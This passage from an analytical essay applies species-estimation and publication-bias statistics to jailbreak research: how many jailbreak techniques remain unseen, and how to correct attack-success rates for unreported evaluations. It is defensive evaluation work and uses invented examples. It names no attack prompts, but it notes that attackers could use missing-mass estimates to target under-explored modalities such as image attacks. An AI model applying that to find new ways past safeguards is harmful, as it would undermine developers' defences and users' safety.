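A single estimate can be much further off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n, or a typical error of 5.5 percentage points with 200 reports. An approximate 95% interval, based on the numbers of techniques seen once and twice, runs from 3% to 15%. A guarantee that holds for any distribution of techniques is much looser. The one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows an error of 36 points in either direction, and reducing that to five would take more than 10,000 reports.

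### A lower bound on the total

The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses the same counts to estimate how many techniques exist. Let f₁ be the number of techniques seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n, which hardly matters here,

estimated total = techniques seen + f₁² / (2f₂) = 42 + 18² / (2 × 9) = 60

The formula comes from comparing the techniques seen never, once and twice. Suppose technique i appears in μᵢ reports on average and its count follows a Poisson distribution. Then the expected numbers are

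f₀ = Σ exp(−μᵢ)

f₁ = Σ μᵢ exp(−μᵢ)

f₂ = Σ μᵢ² exp(−μᵢ) / 2

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so the number of unseen techniques, f₀, is at least f₁²/(2f₂). It equals this minimum only if every technique is equally common. Chao's estimate is therefore a lower bound on the total number of techniques, although it can exceed the true total by chance in a particular sample.

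The true total can be far above the bound. Suppose another 1,000 techniques also work, but each appears in only one report in a million. With 200 reports, the chance of seeing none of them is 82%, so the estimate would usually stay near 60 when the real total was 1,060. The missing mass would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is why it is much easier to estimate than the number of techniques. The missing mass is also more useful for assessing ordinary misuse, because a technique that almost nobody tries adds little risk. But someone who needs only one working attack and has plenty of time may still find one of the thousand.

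### Testing software as a search for species

Software testers already use these estimators. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find bugs. In its main tests, each input counts as an individual animal, and the path it takes through the code counts as its species. If no bug has appeared, every input that would trigger one must take an unseen path, so the chance that the next input triggers a bug is at most the missing mass.

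His example is a week of fuzzing an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The chance of a new path on the next input was 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million, and Chao's formula gave a total of roughly 6,370 paths. After 24 hours the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200. That was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The final estimate was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

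Earlier in the same run, the number of paths had seemed to level off at about 3,000, then jumped just before the sixth hour. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further variations of it, so one lucky input can lead it to a region of new code. Böhme compares such regions to Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. A new jailbreak idea could have the same effect if dozens of variations on it also work.

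He then ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. Chao's estimate settled to within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours on four of them, and in 48 hours on the other two. The reference value was itself the estimate after 100 hours, so this is only limited evidence that the estimates were accurate. On one of the two slower programs, the fuzzer had found an average of 7,656 paths after 100 hours, but 10,846 after 800 hours. On the other, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93.3% after 48 hours to 88.6% after 100, because the estimated total grew faster than the number found.

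Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that later evaluations found such estimates tend to be too low. They suspect this happens because fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, and have published a plan to test this on artificial programs where they know how much code is reachable.

### An upper bound that is often too low

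Developers can learn little from a fuzzer's random inputs about what customers will encounter. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) therefore apply Good–Turing to reports from pre-release testers. They argue that if each report is a random draw from future users' experience, the number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports, is a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect nobody saw in testing.

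They model defects as a mix of some common ones and infinitely many extremely rare ones. The best-fitting version of this model treats every singleton as one of the rare defects. Some singletons are actually fairly common defects that turned up only once by chance, so the estimate overstates the missing mass on average. This is correct and also follows from the two sums above. But an estimate that is slightly too high on average can still be too low in nearly half of all samples, as their simulations show. The table gives their results for a program with 20 equally common defects.

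| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 50 reports, the "upper bound" covers the true value only 57% of the time, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound should do so at least 95% of the time. With 100 reports, coverage rises to 89%, but mainly because the testers had seen all 20 defects in about 89% of those samples. The true missing mass was then zero, so no estimate could be too low. When at least one defect was missing, the bound almost always failed. The true value was then at least 5%, and the estimate could reach that only if five or more defects had appeared exactly once, when on average fewer than one did.

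Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and point to methods for bounding its error. For the 200 jailbreak reports, the estimate is 9%, and an approximate 95% upper bound would be 14%. They also suggest testing until the estimate falls below the risk a developer will tolerate. That rule reintroduces the winner's curse, because testing is most likely to stop when noise makes the estimate too low.

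### What counts as one technique

All of these estimates depend on deciding when two reports describe the same technique. Biologists find this kind of judgment hard even with animals. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. Jailbreaks have no agreed classification, and one attack appeared under 29 names in the corpus of 932 papers described earlier. The table shows how different ways of grouping techniques would affect the 200 invented reports.

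| How the analyst counts | Reports | Techniques | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Chao's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 200 | 42 | 18 | 9 | 9% | 60 |
| Merges 12 of the singletons into common techniques | 200 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 3% | 32 |
| Splits each technique seen twice into two | 200 | 51 | 36 | 0 | 18% | about 680 |
| Keeps one entry per technique | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 100% | about 880 |

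(When no technique appears twice, Chao's formula replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.)

Merging a dozen rare variants nearly halves the estimated total, while splitting nine techniques multiplies it by 11. A judge's false positives can similarly inflate the estimate if the analyst records each of these failed attacks as a new technique that appears only once.

The last row is what we would get from a typical public list. Such a list has one entry for each technique, however many people found it, so every entry is a singleton and the estimated chance that the next jailbreak is new is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas avoid public bug archives because most defects also appear there once, regardless of how many users encountered them.

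Researchers can miss repeat successes of the same technique even when they run the tests themselves. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an AI agent tried to extract a secret from each model in a catalogue and crossed a model off after the first success. Of its 300 successes, 119 used French and 51 used one of 32 other languages. These counts don't show how many models each language would have worked on, because techniques tried later had fewer models left to break.

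With a fixed list of categories, a search can look complete just because the list is short. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated tool that sorts attacks on AI agents into 12 strategies and nine kinds of risk. The first 500 successful attacks included every strategy and every kind of risk, but later attacks kept adding new combinations of the two. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures how evenly a tool's findings are spread over a list of categories, but the score doesn't measure how many categories are missing from the list.

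Many jailbreaks also combine several techniques, which inflates the Good–Turing estimate if an analyst counts each technique separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example from fuzzing in which a single test reaches 23 pieces of code for the first time. Dividing the 23 singletons by one test gives a "probability" of 23. The paper instead counts the tests that contain at least one singleton, which reduced the median error on real programs to a fifth. If the 18 singletons in the jailbreak example had all come from six reports, this method would lower the estimate from 9% to 3%.

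### Which attackers the estimate describes

Even with a good classification, the 9% applies only to another report from the same source. If the reports come from a bounty, the estimate describes people who join bounties and try to make the model comply with the requests the bounty pays for. A criminal group might use mostly techniques that never appear in the reports. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats specifying the source of prompts as a basic requirement. Its method for estimating how often prompts trigger a rare behaviour begins by defining an explicit, reproducible distribution of prompts.

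The estimate also assumes that reports are independent, but jailbreakers copy one another. If a known technique spreads and 50 more people report it, the estimated missing mass falls from 9% (18/200) to 7.2% (18/250), even though nobody has learned anything about the unseen techniques.

Patches are another problem, because the estimators assume that the set of working techniques stays the same. Suppose 60 techniques work and team A finds 30. The developer fixes 15 of those before team B starts, leaving 45. Suppose B then finds 40% of these, or 18 techniques, including six of A's. The capture–recapture estimate is 30 × 18 / 6 = 90, twice the 45 that still work.

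Attackers may also respond to a patch by switching to techniques that still work. If the developer of the model with 200 reports blocks the 15 most common techniques, it removes about 82% of the attacks in the sample. If attackers then use the remaining techniques in the same proportions as before, about half of their successful attacks will use techniques missing from the reports, because unseen techniques accounted for 9 of the remaining 18 percentage points.

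Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate automatically allows for defects hidden behind other defects, since a user can't reach a hidden defect more often than the one in front of it. That argument works if the defect in front is also unseen. If testers saw it many times and the developer then fixed it, users it once stopped can reach any defects behind it, and the old estimate doesn't include that risk. They describe each estimate as a snapshot, so a developer has to collect new reports after every fix.

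The number of unseen techniques is hardest to estimate when an attacker looks for them on purpose. Böhme excludes tools designed to reach a new path with every input, because their results contain no repeats. Some red-teaming rewards the same behaviour. For example, Wei and colleagues score their tool partly on how much the attacks it finds differ from known ones.

An attacker could use Good–Turing to decide where to look for new jailbreaks. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm that estimates the missing mass of several sources to choose which one to query next. Suppose 160 of the 200 jailbreak reports are text attacks, with six singletons, and 40 are image attacks, with 12 singletons. The estimated missing mass is about 4% for text and 30% for images. The attacker would concentrate on images, for which the overall estimate of 9% is far too low.

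*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposes estimators corrected for adaptive search, in which a fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns. But a fuzzer learns by fixed rules that a statistician can model, and it would be much harder to model how a person thinks of a new jailbreak.

### The data a usable estimate would need

No published work seems to use capture–recapture, Good–Turing or Chao's method to estimate how many jailbreak techniques remain unseen. The closest is probably *CoFiBreak* (2026), which compares automated attack methods using rarefaction curves, a tool from ecology. It shuffles each method's successful attacks 80 times and calculates the average number of distinct strategies in the first 10, 20 or any other number of attacks. At the same number of successes, CoFiBreak's method had found 1.6 to 2 times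 as many strategies as a rival called SEMA, depending on the model. The curves allow a fair comparison when one method has more successes than the other, but they stop at the number of attacks observed and don't estimate how many strategies remain unseen.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) apply Chao's method to a related problem, estimating how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. They count a fragment only if adding it repeatedly changes the model's behaviour, and they break longer fragments into the smallest pieces that still do so. A similar rule could help jailbreak analysts, who could count something as a separate technique only if removing it makes the attack fail. Spangher and colleagues stress that their estimate covers only what their own sources of fragments have yet to produce, not what another search might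 find.

Developers could collect most of the data that these methods need:

- Bounties would have to keep duplicate reports, along with the date and who found each one. They would probably also have to pay something for duplicates, or people would stop submitting them.
- Separate teams would have to attack the same version of a model over the same period, without sharing notes or a playbook.
- Logs of every attempt, including failures, would show whether a team tried a technique and failed or never tried it.
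- At least two people would have to classify the techniques independently, so that an analyst could check how much the estimate depends on the classification.

Anthropic's first classifier bounty came fairly close to providing the data for such an estimate, since Sharma and colleagues had 113 reports and logs of participants' queries. An analyst with access to the reports could count how many techniques exactly one participant found and how many exactly two did, and put those counts into Chao's formula. But with only 113 reports, a Good–Turing estimate could typically be off by as much as seven percentage points.

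*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to test such an estimate. In fuzzing, analysts often count how many blocks of time reach each piece of code. The estimated total shouldn't change much if they use blocks of an hour instead of 15 minutes, and if it does, the estimate is probably unreliable. Liyanage and colleagues plan to check 12 estimators this way on 32 real programs. A bounty's organiser could do the same by counting how many participants found each kind of jailbreak, and then how many groups of participants did. Agreement between the two estimates wouldn't prove them right, since a playbook shared by all participants would bias both.

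Some methods estimate unseen risk without counting techniques. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that each query produces a harmful response. They found that the highest of these chances rises predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses the statistics of extreme events, to predict how harmful a model's responses to new queries will be. Neither method requires defining a technique, but both need the test queries to resemble future ones, so an attacker who invents a new kind of query could do much better than they predict.

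## Correcting for results that were never reported

If testers don't report some of their results, an analyst who wants the average of all the results has to correct for the missing ones. Statisticians in medicine and economics have developed several ways to do this, and one invented example is enough to compare them.

Suppose testers run 200 evaluations of the same model, and each produces an ASR. The high-scoring evaluations average 70% and the low-scoring ones average 20%. Testers report most of the high scores and few of the low ones, but within each group the exact score doesn't affect whether they report it.

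| | High-scoring | Low-scoring | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Mean ASR | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Share reported | 90% | 30% | 54% |
| Reported | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| Unreported | 8 | 84 | 92 |

The true mean is 40%, but the 108 reported evaluations have a mean of 53%.

### Weighting each report by its chance of appearing

Inverse probability weighting counts each reported result as one divided by its chance of being reported, much as the weights for abandoned searches did. The 72 high scores count as 72/0.9 = 80 evaluations and the 36 low scores as 36/0.3 = 120, so

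weighted mean = (80 × 70% + 120 × 20%) / 200 = 40%

The method depends on accurate reporting rates. If an analyst assumes testers report 60% of low scores when they actually report 30%, the 36 low scores count as 60 evaluations and the weighted mean is 49%, which leaves almost two thirds of the original error.

None of the reporting rates can be zero either. If testers never report low scores, the estimate is 70% however many low-scoring evaluations they ran. Very low rates are nearly as bad. If each of the 120 low scores has a 1% chance of being reported, none will be reported 30% of the time. One low-scoring report would bring the estimate down to about 42%, and three to about 31%.

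As with abandoned searches, the analyst also has to know everything that affects both reporting and the result. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) call this unrealistic for medical data and propose a method that needs less information. It weights by the causes of selection that the analyst can observe in the whole population, then takes the worst case over the others. The data still have to record those other causes for the people who were selected. A jailbreaker who fears legal trouble rarely mentions it in a report, so this method would not fully solve the problem for jailbreaks.

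If a register lists every evaluation, an analyst can estimate the reporting rates instead of guessing them. Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting*, do this for clinical trials, using the fact that the weighted reports should add up to the number of registered trials. In the example, with reporting rates a for high scores and b for low ones,

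72/a + 36/b = 200

The mistaken 60% fails this check because it gives a total of 140. But rates of 60% for high scores and 45% for low ones would pass it and give a mean of 50%, so the analyst needs a second equation. Huang and colleagues get it from each trial's planned size, which registers usually record. Suppose high-scoring evaluations use 100 requests on average and low-scoring ones 400, so that the register shows 56,000 planned requests in total. Then

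7,200/a + 14,400/b = 56,000

and the only solution to both equations is 90% and 30%. This works only if size is related to the score but has no separate effect on reporting. If both kinds of evaluation had the same average size, the second equation would just repeat the first.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 73 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 50 of them published. The FDA had results for all 73, so the method's estimates could be compared with the average effect across all the trials, which was 0.344. The published trials alone averaged 0.409, with a 95% confidence interval that started at 0.366 and so excluded the full average. Given the published results and only the planned sizes of the 23 unpublished trials, the method produced estimates from 0.330 to 0.339, depending on the formula that linked a trial's result to its chance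 of publication.

The correction was less reliable for a heart drug with 12 published trials and three unpublished ones. Using one formula, it showed practically no selective publication, while using a similar formula, it suggested there might be some. In simulations, correcting with the wrong formula could leave considerable bias, although usually less than not correcting at all.

### Heckman's model

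In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed modelling the results and the reporting process together. In its simplest form, his selection model has two equations:

Y = μ + ε

R = 1 if c(Z) + u > 0, and 0 otherwise

Y is the ASR, μ is the mean we want, and R is 1 for a reported result. Z is a recorded fact that affects reporting but not the ASR. The terms ε and u stand for everything else that affects the result and the decision to report it, and the model assumes that they are jointly normally distributed. If high scores make people keener to report, ε and u are correlated, and the mean of the reported results is

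E[Y | R = 1, Z] = μ + κ × φ(c)/Φ(c)

Here κ is the covariance of ε and u (with u scaled to have a variance of 1), Φ(c) is the share of results reported at a given value of Z, and φ is the height of the bell curve at c. The last fraction falls towards zero as the share reported approaches 100%. An analyst can therefore see how the reported mean changes as that share rises, and extrapolate to 100%.

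Suppose an organiser waits until all 200 evaluations are finished, then offers a randomly chosen half of the testers help writing up their results. The offer can't affect the scores, so any difference between the two groups' reported means must come from selection or chance.

| | Offered help | Not offered help |
|---|---|---|
| High scores reported | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Low scores reported | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
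| Share reported | 70% | 38% |
| Mean of reported scores | 48.6% | 62.1% |

For the same 108 reports, the fraction φ(c)/Φ(c) is 0.50 for testers who were offered help and 1.00 for the others. Solving the two equations gives a μ of 35%, which is closer to the truth than 53% but too low. The error comes from assuming normality, since these scores form two clusters at 70% and 20% instead of a bell curve. Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, note that Heckman's original estimator relies heavily on normality. Without a variable like the offer of help, the whole correction would depend on that assumption.

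It is hard to find such a variable in existing jailbreak data:

- Non-disclosure agreements affect reporting, but Anthropic requires one for CBRN jailbreaks and not for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A comparison would mix the effect of the agreement with differences between the two domains.
- Some developers have nowhere to send a jailbreak report, but those developers may also spend less on safeguards.
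- The US government's directive on Fable 5 may have made people more cautious about publishing, but Anthropic also changed the safeguards before the model returned.
- A team that finishes just before a conference deadline is more likely to submit a paper than one that finishes just after it. But teams may also hurry to meet a deadline when their attack is working.

An organiser could create a suitable variable, as in the example, by offering randomly chosen testers help or payment for writing up their results. The offer would have to come as a surprise after testing, because testers who expected it might search harder for jailbreaks.

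### Selection models for published studies

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, has its own selection models. Copas and Shi adapted Heckman's approach for it, but Huang and colleagues think making publication depend on statistical significance is more natural. Vevea and Hedges built a model of this kind in the 1990s. It sorts studies into bands by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, and gives each band its own relative chance of publication. If far fewer studies appear just above the usual 5% threshold than the rest of the distribution predicts, the model estimates a lower chance of publication for studies there and gives more weight to the ones that do appear.

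Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, work out when published results alone are enough to estimate these chances. Let p(x) be the chance that a study with result x gets published, and f(x | θ) the distribution of results when the true effect is θ. Published results then follow

f(x | θ, published) = f(x | θ) × p(x) / E[p(X) | θ]

As with truncated reporting times, a constant that multiplies every p(x) cancels, so published results can show only the ratios between publication chances. These ratios are enough to estimate the mean, but not the number of evaluations. In the example, weights of 1 for high scores and 3 for low ones give a mean of 40%, whether the publication rates are 90% and 30% or 30% and 10%. The 108 reports would come from 200 evaluations in the first case and 600 in the second.

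One way to estimate the ratio of the reporting rates is to repeat the published studies. Suppose 30 of the 200 evaluations would score high at first and low when repeated, and another 30 would do the reverse. Without selection, the two numbers should be about equal, because it is arbitrary which run comes first. But testers report 90% of evaluations that first score high and 30% of those that first score low, so the record will contain 27 of the first kind and 9 of the second. Dividing 27 by 9 gives 3, the ratio of the reporting rates. Andrews and Kasy applied this approach to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, and estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

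Repeating a jailbreak evaluation is harder to interpret because the developer may have patched the model in the meantime. A patch makes high scores fall on the second run, which looks the same as the effect of selective publication. The people repeating the tests must also publish whatever they find, because publishing only when they debunk a famous attack would bias the comparison again.

Andrews and Kasy's other approach compares precise studies with imprecise ones, so it doesn't need replications. The two groups should have the same average result if nobody publishes selectively. For research on minimum wages, this comparison suggested that studies finding a significant negative effect on employment were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. For studies of mass deworming and children's weight, the estimate was too noisy to tell whether there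 was any selection.

This comparison works only if a study's true effect is unrelated to its standard error and the result affects publication only through its statistical significance. Neither assumption fits jailbreak papers well. An ASR's standard error depends on the ASR itself. With 100 independent requests, it is 5 points for an ASR of 50% and 2.2 points for an ASR of 5%. Small evaluations may also have higher success rates because they often involve skilled people attacking by hand, while large ones run a fixed list of prompts. This difference could look like selective publication. The second assumption is doubtful because a 40% success rate is clearly different from zero even without a statistical test. Publication is more likely to depend on whether the attack beats the previous best or breaks a famous model, and those thresholds change every few months.

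Papers also use different judges and threat models. Andrews and Kasy's model allows the true effect to vary between studies, but an average of those effects is useful only if the studies measure roughly the same thing. When one judge gives the translation attack 96% and another gives it 2.7%, the mean over papers depends largely on how many used each judge. An analyst can fit the model separately for each combination of judge, threat model and budget, but few combinations would have enough papers.

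### Filling in the missing results

Researchers can also publish a study but omit some of its results, as when a team tests an attack on eight models and writes up three. Medical statisticians call this outcome reporting bias. In July 2026 Burgwinkel, Fontana and Held (2026), in *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis*, proposed correcting it with multiple imputation, which means filling the gaps many times with plausible values. Their method has four steps:

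1. Fit a model to the reported results.
2. Draw values for the missing results from that model, as if they were like the reported ones, and repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Give more weight to the completed data sets in which the imputed results are low, because low results are more likely to go unreported.
4. Take the weighted average of the estimates from all the data sets.

A selection weight determines how strongly the third step favours low results. It measures how quickly the log-odds of reporting rise with the result. In the invented example, the odds of reporting are 9 to 1 for high scores and 3 to 7 for low ones, a ratio of 21. The table shows what the method would give for different assumed ratios with an unlimited number of imputations.

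| Assumed odds ratio | Mean of the 92 missing scores | Mean of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 34% | 45% |
| 21 (correct) | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | 21% | 38% |

The data can't show which row is right, so Burgwinkel and colleagues recommend trying a range of selection weights. They did this for trials of an epilepsy drug. Eleven of 12 trials reported whether patients' seizures fell by half, and the correction barely changed that result. Only six reported whether seizures stopped completely, and the correction made that effect noticeably smaller.

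They also simulated 13,824 scenarios, 1,900 times each. Estimates were generally more biased the further the assumed selection was from the true selection, and confidence intervals contained the true value less often when the two differed. Correcting for selection that hadn't happened did little harm in the simulations, but that may not hold for jailbreaks. If testers in the example had reported 54% of results at random and an analyst assumed an odds ratio of 21, the estimate would be about 32% instead of 40%.

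Even the right selection weight didn't always reduce the bias. When studies differed greatly and reporting depended on statistical significance, correcting one outcome on its own left a bias of about 0.2 for a true effect of 0.4, as large as with no correction. Using a second, fully reported outcome as well reduced the bias if the two outcomes were correlated. For jailbreaks, the second outcome could be another measure from the same evaluation, such as how often the model refused. The simulations also somewhat overstate how well the correction works, because the analysis used the true amount of variation between studies, which a real analyst would have to estimate.

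The method would have a practical problem with as many missing results as in the invented example. The simulated analyses had about ten at most, and the example has 92. Draws based on the reported scores would make about 61 of the 92 high on average, but the correct number is 8. Even the lowest of 1,000 imputed data sets would typically have about 47 high scores. That data set would get most of the weight, so the estimate would be about 50% even with the correct selection weight. Weighting each imputed score separately would avoid this.

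### Bounds on the mean

Worst-case bounds, like those for abandoned searches, also work for a mean with missing scores, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. The 108 reported evaluations are 54% of the total, and each of the others must have an ASR between 0% and 100%, so

lowest possible mean = 0.54 × 53.3% + 0.46 × 0% = 29%

highest possible mean = 0.54 × 53.3% + 0.46 × 100% = 75%

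The interval is 46 points wide because 46% of the results are missing. Running more evaluations won't narrow it unless testers also report a larger share of the results.

Assuming a limit on selection narrows the range of possible means. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) limits how far the mean of the unobserved values can be from the mean of the observed ones. If the 92 unreported scores average within 30 points of the reported ones, the overall mean is between 40% and 67%. A limit of 20 points gives 44% to 63%, which excludes the true mean because the actual gap is 29 points. A researcher who chooses the sample at random can calculate in advance how likely the gap is to exceed a given limit, but if testers decide for themselves whether to report, the researcher has to set the limit by judgment.

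Another option is to assume a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest reporting chances. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that finds the lowest and highest means that any set of weights within such a limit can produce. For simplicity, suppose that every high-scoring evaluation scores 70% and every low-scoring one 20%.

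| Reporting chances differ by at most a factor of | Possible mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 45% to 60% |
| 3 | 40% to 63% |
| 9 | 29% to 67% |

The true ratio is 3, so any smaller limit excludes the right answer. Computing these intervals doesn't require the total number of evaluations. If a register shows that there were 200, the interval for a factor of 3 narrows slightly, to between 40% and 61%, because each report must stand for at least one evaluation. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) similarly tighten intervals using facts such as a survey's response rate and the population's average characteristics.

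Miratrix and colleagues also narrow intervals by assuming something about the shape of the distribution. They analysed the maths scores of 847 Aymara students in Chile who took a university admission test, to estimate what the average would have been if all Aymara students had taken it. The observed mean was 502. Allowing a factor of 9 gave an interval from 410 to 591, and assuming that scores are symmetric narrowed it to between 426 and 578. The same assumption would be hard to defend for ASRs, which can cluster near 0% for well-defended models and near 100% for weak ones.

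The randomised offer of help can narrow the bounds without assuming normality. Testers offered help reported 70 of their 100 evaluations, so the mean for that half is between 34% and 64%. Because the organiser chose these testers at random, the same interval applies to all 200 evaluations, apart from sampling error.

As a best guess, the middle of an interval can be almost as wrong as the uncorrected mean. For a factor of 3, the midpoint is 51%. Guo and colleagues show that the midpoint minimises the worst possible error in large samples when the total number of ratings is unknown, but it can still be inaccurate in a particular case. They tested it on hotel ratings, where private surveys had a mean of 5.53 on a seven-point scale and public reviews had a mean of 5.75. The midpoint was 5.66. A second correction, which also used the number of people who hadn't posted a review, gave 6.03, which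 was further from the private survey mean than the uncorrected public mean was.

### A register of attempts and a follow-up sample

Most of these methods work better, or only work at all, if the analyst knows that there were 200 evaluations. Andrews and Kasy point out that knowing unpublished studies exist changes the problem from truncation to censoring. A register would supply the total if testers entered each evaluation before starting it. An entry would need the model version, the type of attack, the harmful requests, the judge and the planned budget, but not the attack prompts.

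Medicine has had such registers for decades, and they haven't ended selective reporting. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review of 137 trials in five leading medical journals, in which the main outcome in 18% of the publications didn't match the register. A register of jailbreak evaluations would need similar checks, since a team could try an attack privately and register it only after it worked. *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024), which extends register-based weighting to comparisons of several treatments, assumes that a thorough search of registers can identify every unpublished study. If there were one unregistered evaluation for every registered one, the total of 200 would be only half the true number.

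The register would also make it possible to follow up the missing results. In the example, an organiser could pick 23 of the 92 unreported evaluations at random and obtain their scores. Those scores would average about 24%, so

overall mean = 0.54 × 53.3% + 0.46 × 24.3% = 40%

With 23 evaluations, the margin of error from sampling is about 2 points in either direction. The resulting interval is much narrower than 29% to 75%, and getting it takes a quarter of the work of tracking down every missing result. With only ten evaluations, the margin is about 4 points. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) describes how survey agencies can choose the size of a follow-up sample by simulating samples of different sizes under plausible assumptions about the missing answers.

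*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions for this approach. Among cases with the same recorded facts, a missing result's chance of being recovered must not depend on the result, and every missing case must have some chance of being recovered. These conditions resemble the ones for ordinary weighting, but they are much easier to meet here because the researcher chooses whom to follow up. The follow-up also tests the assumption that unreported results resemble reported ones. In the example they clearly do not, at 24% against 53%.

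Testers who refuse to share their results can reintroduce the bias. If five of the 23 refuse, the worst-case bounds on the overall mean are 10 points apart, before allowing for sampling error. Levis and colleagues discuss a telephone survey of patients who had left their health plan after weight-loss surgery, and note that whether a patient responds may depend on how well the surgery worked. Reviewing medical records avoids this problem because it doesn't need the patient's cooperation. Similarly, an auditor could read saved transcripts of evaluations if testers agreed to this when they registered.

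### Effort logs and random assignment

Even a complete register of evaluations can mislead if it omits how much effort testers put into each one. In the example, testers may have abandoned many of the unreported evaluations early. If so, the 40% figure is correct for the evaluations as they were run, but not for what the same testers would have achieved with equal time on each. Logs of hours, queries, successes and reasons for stopping would let an analyst compare evaluations at the same level of effort.

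Comparisons between models also depend on who tests which one. Suppose two models are equally robust, and that against either one, ten skilled testers each achieve an attack success rate of 60% and ten novices each achieve 20%. If eight skilled testers and two novices choose model A because it is more famous, and the rest test model B, the mean is 52% for A and 28% for B. Neither complete reporting nor weighting by the reporting rate would correct this difference, because every result in the example is already public.

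Assigning ten testers to each model at random gives both models an expected mean of 40%. With so few people, one model could still get more of the skilled testers, and the difference between the two means would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Assigning five skilled testers and five novices to each model removes that source of error, if the organiser can judge skill beforehand. Having everyone attack both models would also remove it, but testers would learn from the model they attacked first. The organiser could randomise the order so that neither model always came second.

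Randomly assigning testers to models has drawbacks. An expert who has spent months studying one model may do poorly on another, so the results would understate how well specialists can jailbreak each model. Volunteers may also lose interest if they can't choose their target, and if they drop out more often when assigned the harder model, the comparison becomes biased again.

### People who will not register

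A criminal has no reason to register an attack, and a company or government agency that searches privately may want to hide which models it is testing. Some independent jailbreakers would also not register, because an entry could be evidence that they broke a developer's usage policy. The chance that any of these groups report their results is practically zero, so reweighting the registered testers' results cannot correct for the missing ones. An auditor also has no list of these unregistered testers from which to draw a follow-up sample.

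The worst-case bounds on the overall mean depend heavily on the share of evaluations that went unregistered. The 200 registered evaluations have a mean of 40%. If they are only half of all those that took place, and nothing is known about the other half, the overall mean could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. If only a tenth went unregistered, the range is 36% to 46%. Nobody knows the real share, and it is probably largest for the most dangerous requests, since people who want to misuse a model have the most reason to hide their attempts.

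A register can still reliably measure something narrower, such as how often professional red-teamers succeed within 40 hours. An organiser could make the estimate more representative of criminal attacks by recruiting testers with skills similar to those of criminals and giving them similar tools, time and goals. Developers' monitoring of misuse could inform those choices, but it misses the attackers who avoid detection, and they may well be the most skilled.
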